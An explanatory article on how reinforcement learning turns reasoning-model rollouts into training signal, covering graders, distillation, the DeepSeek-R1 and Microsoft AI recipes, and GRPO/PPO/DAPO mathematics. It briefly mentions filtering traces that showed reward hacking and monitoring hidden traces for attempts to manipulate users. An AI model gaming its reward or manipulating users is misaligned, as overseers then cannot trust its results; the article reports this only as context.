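# Reinforcement learning on model rollouts: how reasoning produced at inference time becomes training signal

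## Rollouts, rewards and the two places where a model reasons

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts and adjusting it so that the kinds of attempt that scored well become more likely. Since 2024, AI developers have combined the two on a very large scale. They have a model reason through many problems, score the results, and use the scores to update the model, so the model is further trained on text it produced itself.

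Developers have published working recipes for training models on their own reasoning. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reduces the process to a loop of sampling several answers to each of many questions, shifting the model towards the correct ones, and going over the same questions again. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that the accuracy of a model called o1 rose both with more of this training and with more time spent thinking before it answered.

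Lambert describes the training as turning behaviour that worked only occasionally in the original model into something robust. This description leaves open whether training ever adds new abilities, which is still disputed. There is also no settled view of how training affects a model's conduct and written reasoning. Outsiders have little information about how much the public's everyday use of released models contributes to the process.

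### Tokens, weights and training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Software then picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the calculation again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, a model viewed as a rule for assigning these probabilities is called a policy.

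The software picks tokens partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. The training described here depends on that variation, because if a model wrote the same thing every time, its developers would have no better or worse attempts to choose between.

Developers start with random weights and train the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the weights to make each actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world and can continue almost any document, but does not reliably do what a user wants. Given a question, it may write more questions, because some documents continue that way.

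Post-training is all the training that comes after text prediction. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a lecture at Cornell University, Lambert (2026) traces the term to OpenAI, which brought it to public attention with GPT-4 in 2023. He divides the field into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the result is correct. Training with RLVR sets reasoning models apart, though their developers still use the other two methods.

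Inference means running a trained model to produce output, without changing its weights. Every reply from a chatbot is a piece of inference.

### One sum, answered two ways

Lambert illustrates RLVR with the problem of adding up all the prime numbers less than 20. A model that answers immediately has to produce the total in its first token or two. It does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, so it must either find and add eight primes with only one or two tokens' worth of calculation or recall the total from text it has seen. If it wrongly counts 1 as a prime, it will output 78 and have no later step in which to catch the mistake.

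A model that reasons first lists the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, then adds them one at a time, writing down 5, 10, 17, 28, 41, 58 and finally 77. Each running total becomes part of the input to the next calculation, so each step requires at most one easy addition. The model can also correct its mistakes. If it has included 1 in the list, it can write that 1 is not a prime and continue without it. A current model would probably get this sum right either way, but reasoning first makes a difference on problems with fifty steps instead of seven.

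A model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is the text it writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. The blog post *What is reasoning* describes the trace as ordinary text written into a scratchpad, with special tokens marking where it begins and ends. Software detects these tokens and sends the text between them to a stream separate from the answer.

Reasoning models also write out their thinking on tasks other than arithmetic. Lambert compares how two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek respond to a request for a short poem about a goldfish. DeepSeek V3 writes the poem immediately. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 first writes several paragraphs of notes, including candidate images for the bowl, verbs for the fish's movement and a warning against clichés. On harder problems the reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, each of which adds to the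 cost of the answer.

### What the grader sees

Suppose a developer wants to train a weak model on the same sum and has it try eight times. Each complete attempt, including its reasoning, any tool use and its answer, is a rollout. Five rollouts end in 77, two end in 78 because the model counted 1 as a prime, and one ends in 75 because it left out 2.

A grader scores the rollouts. For this problem, it can be a few lines of code. Models in training commonly put their final answer inside a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting, and as Lambert explains, a simple text search can extract it however the model arrived at it. The code compares that answer with 77 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the reward, making the five successful rollouts more probable and the three failures less probable.

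The developer in this example supplied only a question and the number 77, and the model produced the reasoning. That reasoning becomes training signal because the reward applies to the whole rollout, which makes the reasoning tokens more or less probable along with the answer they led to. The grader checks only the final answer, so a trace that reaches 77 because two mistakes cancel out earns the same reward as a flawless one.

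An environment consists of a task, its grader, and any tools, files or simulated software the model may use. The environment for the prime sum is tiny. It would be larger if the model could run Python, and the rollout would then include the program the model wrote and the program's output. For programming tasks, the grader is often a set of tests. In another of Lambert's examples, the model has to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the tests check three of its results, including that the tenth is 55. If all three pass, the reward is 1. Some developers give partial credit.

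Rollouts in real environments can take much longer than this. Lambert's lecture includes a chart from Microsoft AI covering a million rollouts from one day of a production training run. The median rollout on mathematics and science took seven minutes and a single turn. In software engineering, where the model used its tools repeatedly, the median was 93 minutes and 249 turns. Lambert adds that Microsoft AI is not at the frontier, so the leading labs' rollouts may well be even longer.

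Many tasks have no answer that a short program could check. An explanation of opportunity cost, for instance, is judged on clarity and completeness. For such tasks, the grader is usually another model.

### In deployment and in training

When a user types the prime question into a chatbot, the model samples a reasoning trace and then an answer, just as it did for the developer. The two runs could be identical up to the last token, and they differ in what happens afterward.

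In deployment, the answer goes to the user and the model's weights don't change. Even if the model finds an unusually neat method while reasoning, the next user gets the same model. A product may save notes from a conversation and feed them back in later, which gives the model more to read but doesn't change its weights. The reasoning trace serves to improve the current answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, lists only immediate benefits of this kind: reasoning tokens help the model plan, use tools, weigh alternatives and recover from ambiguity.

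Deployed models also let customers choose how much thinking to pay for. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* describes four thinking levels that trade cost against depth. When Google introduced another model, Gemini 4 Argon, in September 2026, it raised the output limit from 64,000 tokens to a million, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. One attempt at a problem can therefore run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Using more computation while a model generates its output to get better results is called inference-time scaling.

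In training, the developer draws a question from a stored collection, samples a batch of rollouts, has the grader score them and changes the weights, so the next batch comes from a slightly different model. Lambert notes that ordinary fine-tuning on example responses passes over its data once or twice, whereas RLVR may pass over the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times. This repetition makes more sense in RLVR than it would with a fixed set of examples, because the model produces new attempts on every pass.

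Scoring rollouts turns inference into training only if the scores are used to change the model's weights. o1's results on the AIME, a 15-problem exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, illustrate the difference. With one attempt at each problem, o1 averaged 74%. When OpenAI sampled 64 attempts and took the most common answer, the average rose to 83%. With 1,000 attempts, ranked by a learned scoring function, it reached 93%. That last procedure has nearly all the parts of a training step, including many rollouts and an automatic judge to score them. But OpenAI used the scores only to choose an answer, not to update the weights, so the model did not get better at later exams.

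The phrase "reasoning produced at inference time" can therefore mislead. Engineers use "inference" for any running of the model, including the vast amount in every reinforcement learning run, but in business the word often means serving customers. Published records show that developers train on rollouts they generate for the purpose. Whether they also train on customers' sessions depends on each company's terms and choices. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a document published with the model to describe its training and safety tests, lists information that users "provide or generate" among the model's training data. That description covers the training data as a whole, so it does not show whether anyone scores the reasoning from those sessions and trains on it.

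### From o1 to the present

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called the new models a specialised extension of a prompting trick that users had known since a May 2022 paper. The trick is to tell an ordinary model to "think step by step", which often improves its answers. Researchers had also trained models on the models' own successful reasoning in 2022 and 2023. According to Lambert, those efforts either did not scale as far as the later ones or improved mathematics but made the models worse at other things.

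OpenAI added scale, and evidence that scale improved results. Its earlier model GPT-4o had solved 12% of the AIME problems, while o1 solved 74%. But o1 had been through the new training and was also thinking at the highest setting, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Two charts in the announcement separate the two better. One plots o1's accuracy on the AIME against the computation spent on training, the other against the computation spent on thinking, and accuracy rises in both.

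The announcement gave much less detail about method. Within days, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) remarked that OpenAI had published little explicit information on how the training worked. OpenAI also hid the raw reasoning traces from users and showed them a summary instead. It cited competitive advantage and its hope of monitoring the traces for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. It thought this monitoring would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely.

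Other developers soon published the kind of detail OpenAI had withheld. DeepSeek released a recipe along with the weights of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and Lambert lists 25 other notable reports on reasoning models from that year. Lambert's lecture says that by 2026 some developers had begun to train many specialist models by reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into one. It also reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. Between early 2024 and late 2026, the share for text prediction falls from 67% to 7%, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%, though the figures for the later quarters are projections. Company documents confirm the method only in outline. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions reinforcement learning that can draw on multi-step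 reasoning and theorem-proving data, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The leading models at the end of 2026 include Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic presented on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Google's Gemini 4 family.

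## The ways a reasoning trace can enter training

A reasoning trace can become training material in four ways. Developers can reward or penalise a model's own traces, have the model imitate only the ones that succeeded, or have it imitate traces from another model. They can also let a model think or search for a long time to find better answers, train it to give those answers without the extra work, and repeat the cycle. Published recipes often use several of these methods in turn, so these categories describe individual stages of training better than finished models.

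### Whose trace it is, and what happens to the failures

In the earlier prime-sum example, reinforcement learning used all eight attempts, including the three failures. The algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the average for the group. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) treats this as a basic limitation of right-or-wrong rewards, because the model must already have some chance of solving a task before it can learn from the rewards.

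Rejection sampling discards the three failures and fine-tunes the model on the five successes, as if a person had written them. The model sees more examples that leave 1 out, but it isn't penalized for counting 1 as a prime. A developer can then sample from the improved model, filter and fine-tune again, a cycle called expert iteration. STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) is an early version for language models. It still needs somebody to supply the correct answer, 77. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods of this kind shift the work of curating data to whatever decides which attempts count as good, rather than removing it.

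Rejection sampling is closely related to reinforcement learning. If the reinforcement learning algorithm gave a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and did not subtract the average reward, failures would contribute nothing to the update and the first step of training would amount to imitating the successes. The two methods differ because subtracting the average gives failures a negative weight.

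In distillation, the text comes from another model. A strong teacher solves a problem, and the student learns to reproduce its trace token by token. The student doesn't need to have solved such a problem itself, so distillation can work where reinforcement learning has no successful attempts to reinforce. Cetin and colleagues report that for small models, distillation has been cheaper than reinforcement learning and notably more effective. According to Li and colleagues, teacher traces can also pass on the teacher's habits, including how it breaks up problems, expresses uncertainty, formats text, uses tools and when it stops.

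### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

DeepSeek (2025) describes two models in its DeepSeek-R1 paper. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek trained it directly from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without the usual fine-tuning on example responses, because the company suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The prompt asked only for reasoning followed by an answer. The model wrote 16 rollouts for each question, a program rewarded correct answers and correct formatting, and an algorithm called GRPO updated the weights. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million rollouts. This was 1.6 passes through the questions, compared with the hundreds that Lambert describes for small question sets.

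R1-Zero's average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% before this training to 77.9% after it. Taking the most common answer from a group of attempts raised the final figure to 86.7%. The single-attempt gain is the clearest published evidence that a base model can become a strong reasoner without any example traces in post-training.

R1-Zero's traces, however, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model did less well at writing and general questions. DeepSeek used a longer, four-stage recipe for R1 itself.

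R1's training began with a "cold start", an imitation stage in which the model was fine-tuned on thousands of traces that read like a person thinking aloud. Cetin and colleagues cite R1 as an example of a general practice in which a lab collects traces from a model that has been through reinforcement learning and uses them to give the original checkpoint a better starting point for the next round. On that account, the cold start is a kind of distillation in which teacher and student share the same base model.

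The second stage was reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. In the third stage, rejection sampling, the model from the second stage wrote candidate answers, and DeepSeek kept good ones and added material on writing and other tasks. The resulting set held about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1. The last stage was a second round of reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps long, on both checkable problems and general requests. Reward models scored the responses to the general requests for helpfulness and safety.

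Accounts differ on which model was fine-tuned in the third stage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes the fine-tuning as continuing from the second-stage model, while Cetin and colleagues write that DeepSeek returned to the original checkpoint between rounds. Continuing would have kept the weight changes from reinforcement learning, and the 800,000 examples would only have consolidated them. Restarting would have discarded those changes, so the model could learn what the earlier rounds had taught only through the text of the examples.

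R1 scored 79.8% on the same mathematics benchmark, according to a Nature Asia press release about the version of the paper published in *Nature*. The longer recipe therefore gained less than two percentage points over R1-Zero. Its main benefits were readable reasoning and a model that people could use for other things.

DeepSeek also trained several smaller models to imitate R1's output, which is plain distillation. One of them, based on the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, clearly beat a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning alone. Lambert objects to this comparison in *RL backlog*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. He argues that R1-Zero-style training was never meant to produce a polished model, and that the fair test would put the small Qwen model through the whole R1 recipe. He expects this would probably beat distillation.

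### Two recipes from 2026

*MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report from Microsoft AI, describes a reasoning model that began reinforcement learning with no prior exposure to reasoning traces. Microsoft AI chose not to use text from language models in pre-training, tried to remove any that was in its sources, and did not distil from other companies' models. It holds that models acquire abilities faster by imitation, but that those abilities are less robust and harder to steer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero started in much the same way, but DeepSeek gave R1 a cold start before reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI kept the trace-free start for its finished model, which scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME.

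Microsoft AI later trained the model to imitate its own traces. Early training runs sometimes collapsed because small numerical differences between the software that generated rollouts and the software that updated the weights built up. Returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse often didn't help, since the damage was already in the weights. So Microsoft AI gathered rollouts from the run, fine-tuned a clean checkpoint on them, and resumed reinforcement learning from there, a method it calls self-distillation. It used the same method to transfer progress to newer base models, and could filter out traces that showed reward hacking.

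Training on about a million traces was enough for the fresh checkpoint to match the model that generated them. Traces from several late checkpoints worked better than traces from the last one alone, perhaps because they were more varied and left the model more to explore when reinforcement learning resumed. Microsoft AI also found that including traces with wrong final answers worked about as well as using only traces with correct ones, but it kept only the correct traces because it had more than it needed.

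This result makes more sense if imitation mainly teaches a way of working, such as how to lay out a problem and when to check a step, than if it teaches correct solutions. A failed attempt can show a way of working as well as a successful one. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) also suggests that training doesn't need the whole trace. GRPO on two Qwen3 models gave better results on all three benchmarks when it ignored the middle 20% of every trace. Those models had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold at the scale of MAI-Thinking-1.

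Microsoft AI trained three specialist models: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for agents that write code and use tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It fine-tuned a single model on traces from all three and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek (2026) also trains specialists and merges them, but uses a different method. For DeepSeek-V4, each specialist goes through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning in its own field. On-policy distillation from more than ten teachers then entirely replaces the previous model's stage of reinforcement learning across all fields together.

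In on-policy distillation the student writes the trace and the teacher supplies the correction. At each token, the training software compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token, and it adjusts the student to bring them closer. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p_student × log(p_student / p_teacher)

The sum is over all possible next tokens. Suppose the student, starting a list of the primes below 20, gives "1" a probability of 0.3 and "2" a probability of 0.7, while a mathematics teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.99. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.78; it would be zero if the two agreed. This corrects the student at the token where it is about to go wrong, instead of giving it a single reward for the whole rollout.

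On-policy distillation combines distillation with reinforcement learning. The student generates the text, as in reinforcement learning, but a teacher provides the training signal. Earlier versions ran on reinforcement learning software and used the log of the ratio between the teacher's and student's probabilities as the advantage. DeepSeek reports that this shortcut makes training noisy and often unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities over the full vocabulary.

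On-policy distillation can take far less compute than reinforcement learning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites the Qwen3 technical report, in which distillation reached 74.4% on the 2024 AIME with 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning used 17,920. The comparison somewhat understates the compute that distillation needs, because the teacher has to be trained first.

### AlphaGo Zero and learning to do without the search

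In the recipes above, the student learns by imitation to reason at length, so one trained on thousand-token traces will write a thousand tokens too. The remaining method is meant to make that extra computation unnecessary, and its best example comes from the board game Go.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how DeepMind trained its Go program, AlphaGo Zero. Training began with a neural network with random weights. Given a board position, the network suggested promising moves and estimated each side's chance of winning, though at first both outputs were worthless. DeepMind then added Monte Carlo tree search, which looked ahead through possible sequences of moves and consulted the network thousands of times to decide which ones to explore. The network played better with search than alone, just as a person plays better after thinking than at a glance.

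Two copies of this combined player played 25,000 games against each other. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. The new network was better than the old one, though not as good as the old one with search. DeepMind then added search to the new network, which produced stronger games, and trained on those.

Christiano described a similar loop, known as iterated distillation and amplification, in the context of AI safety. Amplification means using more inference to get better answers, and distillation is his name for the training step. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games over 40 days, which Ord calculates to be about 1,160 rounds. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, the final network still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional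 player.

The 2,130-point gap between those two ratings also shows how much the network could not learn. Under the standard Elo formula, the weaker side would win roughly one game in 200,000. The trained network had a professional's intuition, but the program still needed search to play far beyond any human.

For a language model, the equivalent of search would be a long reasoning trace. Ord imagines having a model such as GPT-4o reason at length, then training a new model to produce answers of the same quality without the reasoning. In the example of the primes, the first model would work out 77 step by step, and the new model would learn to say "77" at once. The new model would then reason at length from better first guesses and reach answers that the old one could not. Ord thinks this could be a form of recursive self-improvement if it kept working.

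He also gives several reasons for doubt. The distillation step might stop improving the model after a few rounds, or might need a larger model each time. Each round could take too long, or the process could need too many rounds. The engineering could take years. The method might work only in fields like mathematics and programming. Finally, as of October 2025, no lab had visibly made it work for language models.

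Go has two advantages that language lacks. Its rules determine who won, however strong the players become. Li and colleagues note that when language models invent their own problems and label the answers, the labels can become less accurate as the problems get harder. A language model also may not be able to compress a long calculation into the little work it does before its first token, and this limit would be one cause of the plateau that worries Ord.

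One partial version of the loop is TTRL, a 2025 method that has a model attempt a problem many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the model for agreeing with it. The model learns to reach in one attempt answers that previously required a majority vote, though it still writes out its reasoning. If most attempts make the same mistake, such as counting 1 as a prime, the training will reinforce the wrong answer.

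The recipes from 2026 come no closer to the full cycle. Microsoft AI repeats self-distillation over successive rounds, but each new checkpoint learns to write the same kind of long trace. DeepSeek-V4 has one mode that answers without thinking and two that think. DeepSeek produced them by training specialists with different length penalties, and it does not describe teaching the non-thinking mode to match the thinking ones. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) cites several papers from the same year, including some in which a copy of the model that has seen the solution teaches a copy that has not. The teacher's advantage there comes from information, whereas AlphaGo Zero's came from extra computation. Another cited paper, judging by its title, is about why self-distillation sometimes makes reasoning worse. None of this work is a language-model counterpart to AlphaGo Zero's thousand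 rounds, but that is weak evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which publish much less about how they train.

### Mixed and disputed cases

Ord writes that reports suggest OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of its predecessor, o1, but he names no source. Even if the reports are true, nobody outside OpenAI has the details needed to classify the training. If o3 learned to reproduce o1's traces, that was distillation. If it learned to give only o1's final answers, without the reasoning, that was one round of the AlphaGo Zero cycle. OpenAI could also have used the runs to write new practice problems, in which case o1's reasoning might not have entered training.

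A model trained by distillation and then reinforcement learning is easier to classify, because each stage has its own label: the model learns first from a teacher's traces and then from its own. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning significantly improved its distilled models, though it released them without that step. Lambert thinks such gains depend on how well the distilled traces match both the base model's earlier training and the later problems, because fine-tuning nearly always raises scores but can leave a model less room to improve. The teacher still influences the second stage, because reinforcement learning can only select from attempts the model makes, and the teacher has shaped those attempts.

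The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* summarises an experiment in which a model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79% as it learned the contents of a company's documents. On-policy distillation from its starting checkpoint then restored much of the lost ability, bringing the score back to 83%.

The public record is best for companies that release their models' weights. Li and colleagues compare reports on models including Phi-4-reasoning, Llama-Nemotron, Qwen3 and Mistral's Magistral. Some recipes distil heavily before reinforcement learning, some give the model only a brief warm-up first, and some start directly with reinforcement learning. Their survey leaves out closed recipes for lack of evidence. OpenAI has confirmed that it used reinforcement learning for products beyond its o-series models, including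 an agent that operates web browsers and its deep research tool. It trained deep research with the same methods as o1. It has not said how much imitation went into any of these products.

Outsiders have also tried to infer whether one company trained its model on another's traces. When R1 came out, OpenAI and many journalists suggested that DeepSeek had trained it on o1's reasoning. In Interconnects, Lambert calls this extremely unlikely, because OpenAI banned users who tried to extract o1's hidden traces and the training curves in the R1 paper show the model improving through reinforcement learning. But he thinks DeepSeek very likely used ordinary answers from OpenAI's chat models at some point in training, since many labs did so at the time. He doubts that outsiders can settle the question.

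## How scored rollouts change the model's weights

A grader attaches one number to a rollout that may contain thousands of tokens, and policy-gradient methods turn that number into small changes to billions of weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook, reduces these methods to a product of two quantities, the direction in which to move the weights to make an action more likely and a score for how good the action was. The update makes the action more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

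### The policy gradient

Take a single question and imagine a list of every rollout the model could write in reply. Let p(τ) be the probability of a rollout τ, which depends on the weights, and R(τ) its reward. Training tries to raise the expected reward:

J = Σ p(τ) × R(τ)

The sum runs over all possible rollouts. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, J is the model's probability of answering the question correctly.

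Differentiating J shows which way to move the weights. The symbol ∇ stands for the list of derivatives, one for each weight. The grader gives a particular text the same reward whatever the weights are, so only the probabilities change:

∇J = Σ ∇p(τ) × R(τ)

Nobody can compute this sum, because the list of possible rollouts is far too long. Sampling can estimate it, but only if each term carries the probability of its rollout, as in an ordinary average. A rule of calculus supplies the missing factor. The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so ∇p = p × ∇log p, and therefore

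∇J = Σ p(τ) × R(τ) × ∇log p(τ)

The gradient of the expected reward is an average over rollouts drawn from the model itself. A developer can estimate it by sampling a few rollouts, multiplying each reward by the gradient of that rollout's log-probability, and taking the mean.

The logarithm also lets the gradient be computed token by token. A rollout's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the log of a product is a sum, so ∇log p(τ) is the sum of ∇log π(token | everything before it), where π is the policy. Text that a tool returns adds nothing to the sum because its probability doesn't depend on the model's weights. The formula doesn't depend on how the grader works, so a text search or a suite of software tests can serve as the grader.

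Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its answer to the prime-sum problem depends only on the first number it lists. It always reaches 77 and earns a reward of 1 if it starts with 2, and always reaches 78 and earns 0 if it starts with 1. The chance of starting with 2 is p = 1/(1 + e^−w), currently 0.25. The expected reward is also p, so its slope with respect to w is p(1 − p) = 0.1875. Sampling gives the same figure on average. A quarter of rollouts start with 2, and each contributes its reward of 1 times its log-probability gradient of 0.75. The rest contribute nothing, so the average is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

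### Subtracting a baseline

In that example one sample yields either 0.75 or 0, so an estimate from a few samples is noisy, and the failures contribute nothing. Both problems ease if the software subtracts a fixed number b, called a baseline, from every reward. The average stays the same, because the part that the baseline adds is zero:

Σ p(τ) × b × ∇log p(τ) = b × Σ ∇p(τ) = b × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the model's weights are. The argument works for any baseline that doesn't depend on the particular response, a condition that *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) also states for training on rollouts from older weights.

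With the average reward, 0.25, as the baseline, a success in the one-weight model gives an estimate of 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. A failure gives −0.25 × −0.25 = 0.0625, so failures now also push the model towards starting with 2. The mean estimate is still 0.1875, but the standard deviation of a single estimate falls from 0.325 to 0.217, so the same precision needs fewer than half as many rollouts. The average reward is a convenient baseline but not always the best. If the model already started with 2 seven times in ten, subtracting the average would make the estimates noisier.

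An advantage is a reward minus its baseline. Most algorithms in use differ in how they estimate advantages and how they limit the size of each update.

### GRPO on eight rollouts

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. It gets its baseline from other attempts at the same question. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the formula for the advantage of rollout i in a group:

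A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight rollouts reach 77. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58, so the two successes together have the same total weight as the six failures.

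| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.484 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard question gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure on an easy one gets a large negative advantage. The group mean includes the rollout it is subtracted from, which strictly violates the condition that a baseline not depend on that rollout. The effect is minor. With eight rollouts per group, and before the division by the standard deviation, it shrinks the expected gradient to seven-eighths of its size without changing its direction.

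As the first and last rows show, a group gives no signal if its attempts all fail or all succeed. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator. This happens often. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail all eight attempts about two times in three. *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026), which trains models to propose drug-like molecules, leaves such groups out.

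Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE*, a training system for coding agents, goes further and retires tasks that the model solves on every attempt or keeps failing. That saves computation, but it can hide forgetting. The average reward of Snowflake's 4-billion-parameter model on its retired tasks fell from 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. The training curve barely changed, because it counted every retired task as solved.

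### The ratio, the clip and the KL penalty

Rollouts are expensive, so developers often split a batch into several updates. After the first update the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the rollouts. GRPO accounts for this with a ratio for each token:

r = (token's probability under the current weights) / (token's probability under the weights that sampled it)

The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, averages the following quantity over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group:

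min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

and subtracts β × KL(current policy ‖ reference policy).

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model gave a token a probability of 0.30 when it wrote a rollout that turned out to be correct. Raising that probability increases the objective up to 0.36, where the ratio is 1.2. Beyond that, the clipped term is constant, so its gradient is zero and the token no longer contributes to the update. If the rollout was wrong, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 0.24. Because the objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping doesn't remove the gradient when a probability has moved in the wrong direction. If other updates have lowered the probability of a token in a correct rollout to 0.20, the token's gradient still acts to raise it. Probabilities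 can still move past the limits because tokens share weights, so updates meant for some tokens also change the probabilities of others.

The KL penalty uses the same divergence as on-policy distillation, but compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before reinforcement learning. It limits how far the model drifts over the whole run, whereas clipping limits the change within one batch. The coefficient β sets how much the reward must increase to offset a given increase in divergence.

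### PPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO

GRPO took its clipping from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm. OpenAI later used a variant of PPO for ChatGPT. PPO trains an additional model, called a critic or value model, instead of using a group. The critic estimates the expected reward from any point in an unfinished rollout. Lambert points out that this critic is itself a large language model that must be updated throughout training, and its memory use is a main reason developers looked for simpler methods.

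The critic gives each token its own advantage. As *COPC* (2026) sets out the calculation, the software first finds the change in the critic's estimate at each token, adding any reward received there:

δ_t = reward_t + γ × V_(t+1) − V_t

V is the critic's estimate, and γ, often set to 1 for language models, discounts later rewards. The advantage of a token is a weighted sum of the changes from that token onwards, with the weight multiplied by γλ at each step. When λ = 0, only the immediate change counts. If the critic estimates the chance of success at 0.6 before the list of primes begins and at 0.2 after the model writes "1", that token gets an advantage of −0.4. If the model then corrects its error and the estimate rises to 0.7, the advantages of the correcting tokens add up to +0.5. When λ = 1 and γ = 1, the changes add up to the final reward minus the estimate just before that token. If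 the critic's estimates are poor, the advantages will be wrong too.

DAPO keeps GRPO's groups but removes the KL penalty, which hinders training meant to move a base model far towards lengthy reasoning. It keeps sampling until it has enough groups with mixed results, so no batch is full of zero advantages. It also raises the upper clipping limit and keeps the lower one unchanged. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* uses the usual DAPO settings of 0.28 for the upper limit and 0.2 for the lower.

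Raising the limit from 20% to 28% matters for unlikely tokens. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96 before the clip takes effect, but a token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. If the probability of a good but unusual step rises by the maximum factor in each batch, it takes 26 batches to go from 0.001 to 0.1 with a limit of 20%, and 19 with a limit of 28%.

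DAPO's last change deals with rollout length. GRPO averages the loss within each rollout first, so a token in a 10,000-token failure gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a 1,000-token failure. This penalizes long, rambling failures too lightly. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens instead, so every token counts equally.

Dr. GRPO drops the division by each rollout's length too, along with the division by the standard deviation. In the example with two successes, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25. Removing the standard deviation also changes how much each question counts. A question with one success in eight gets 66% of the total weight of one with four successes under GRPO, but only 44% under Dr. GRPO, so training concentrates more on questions of middling difficulty.

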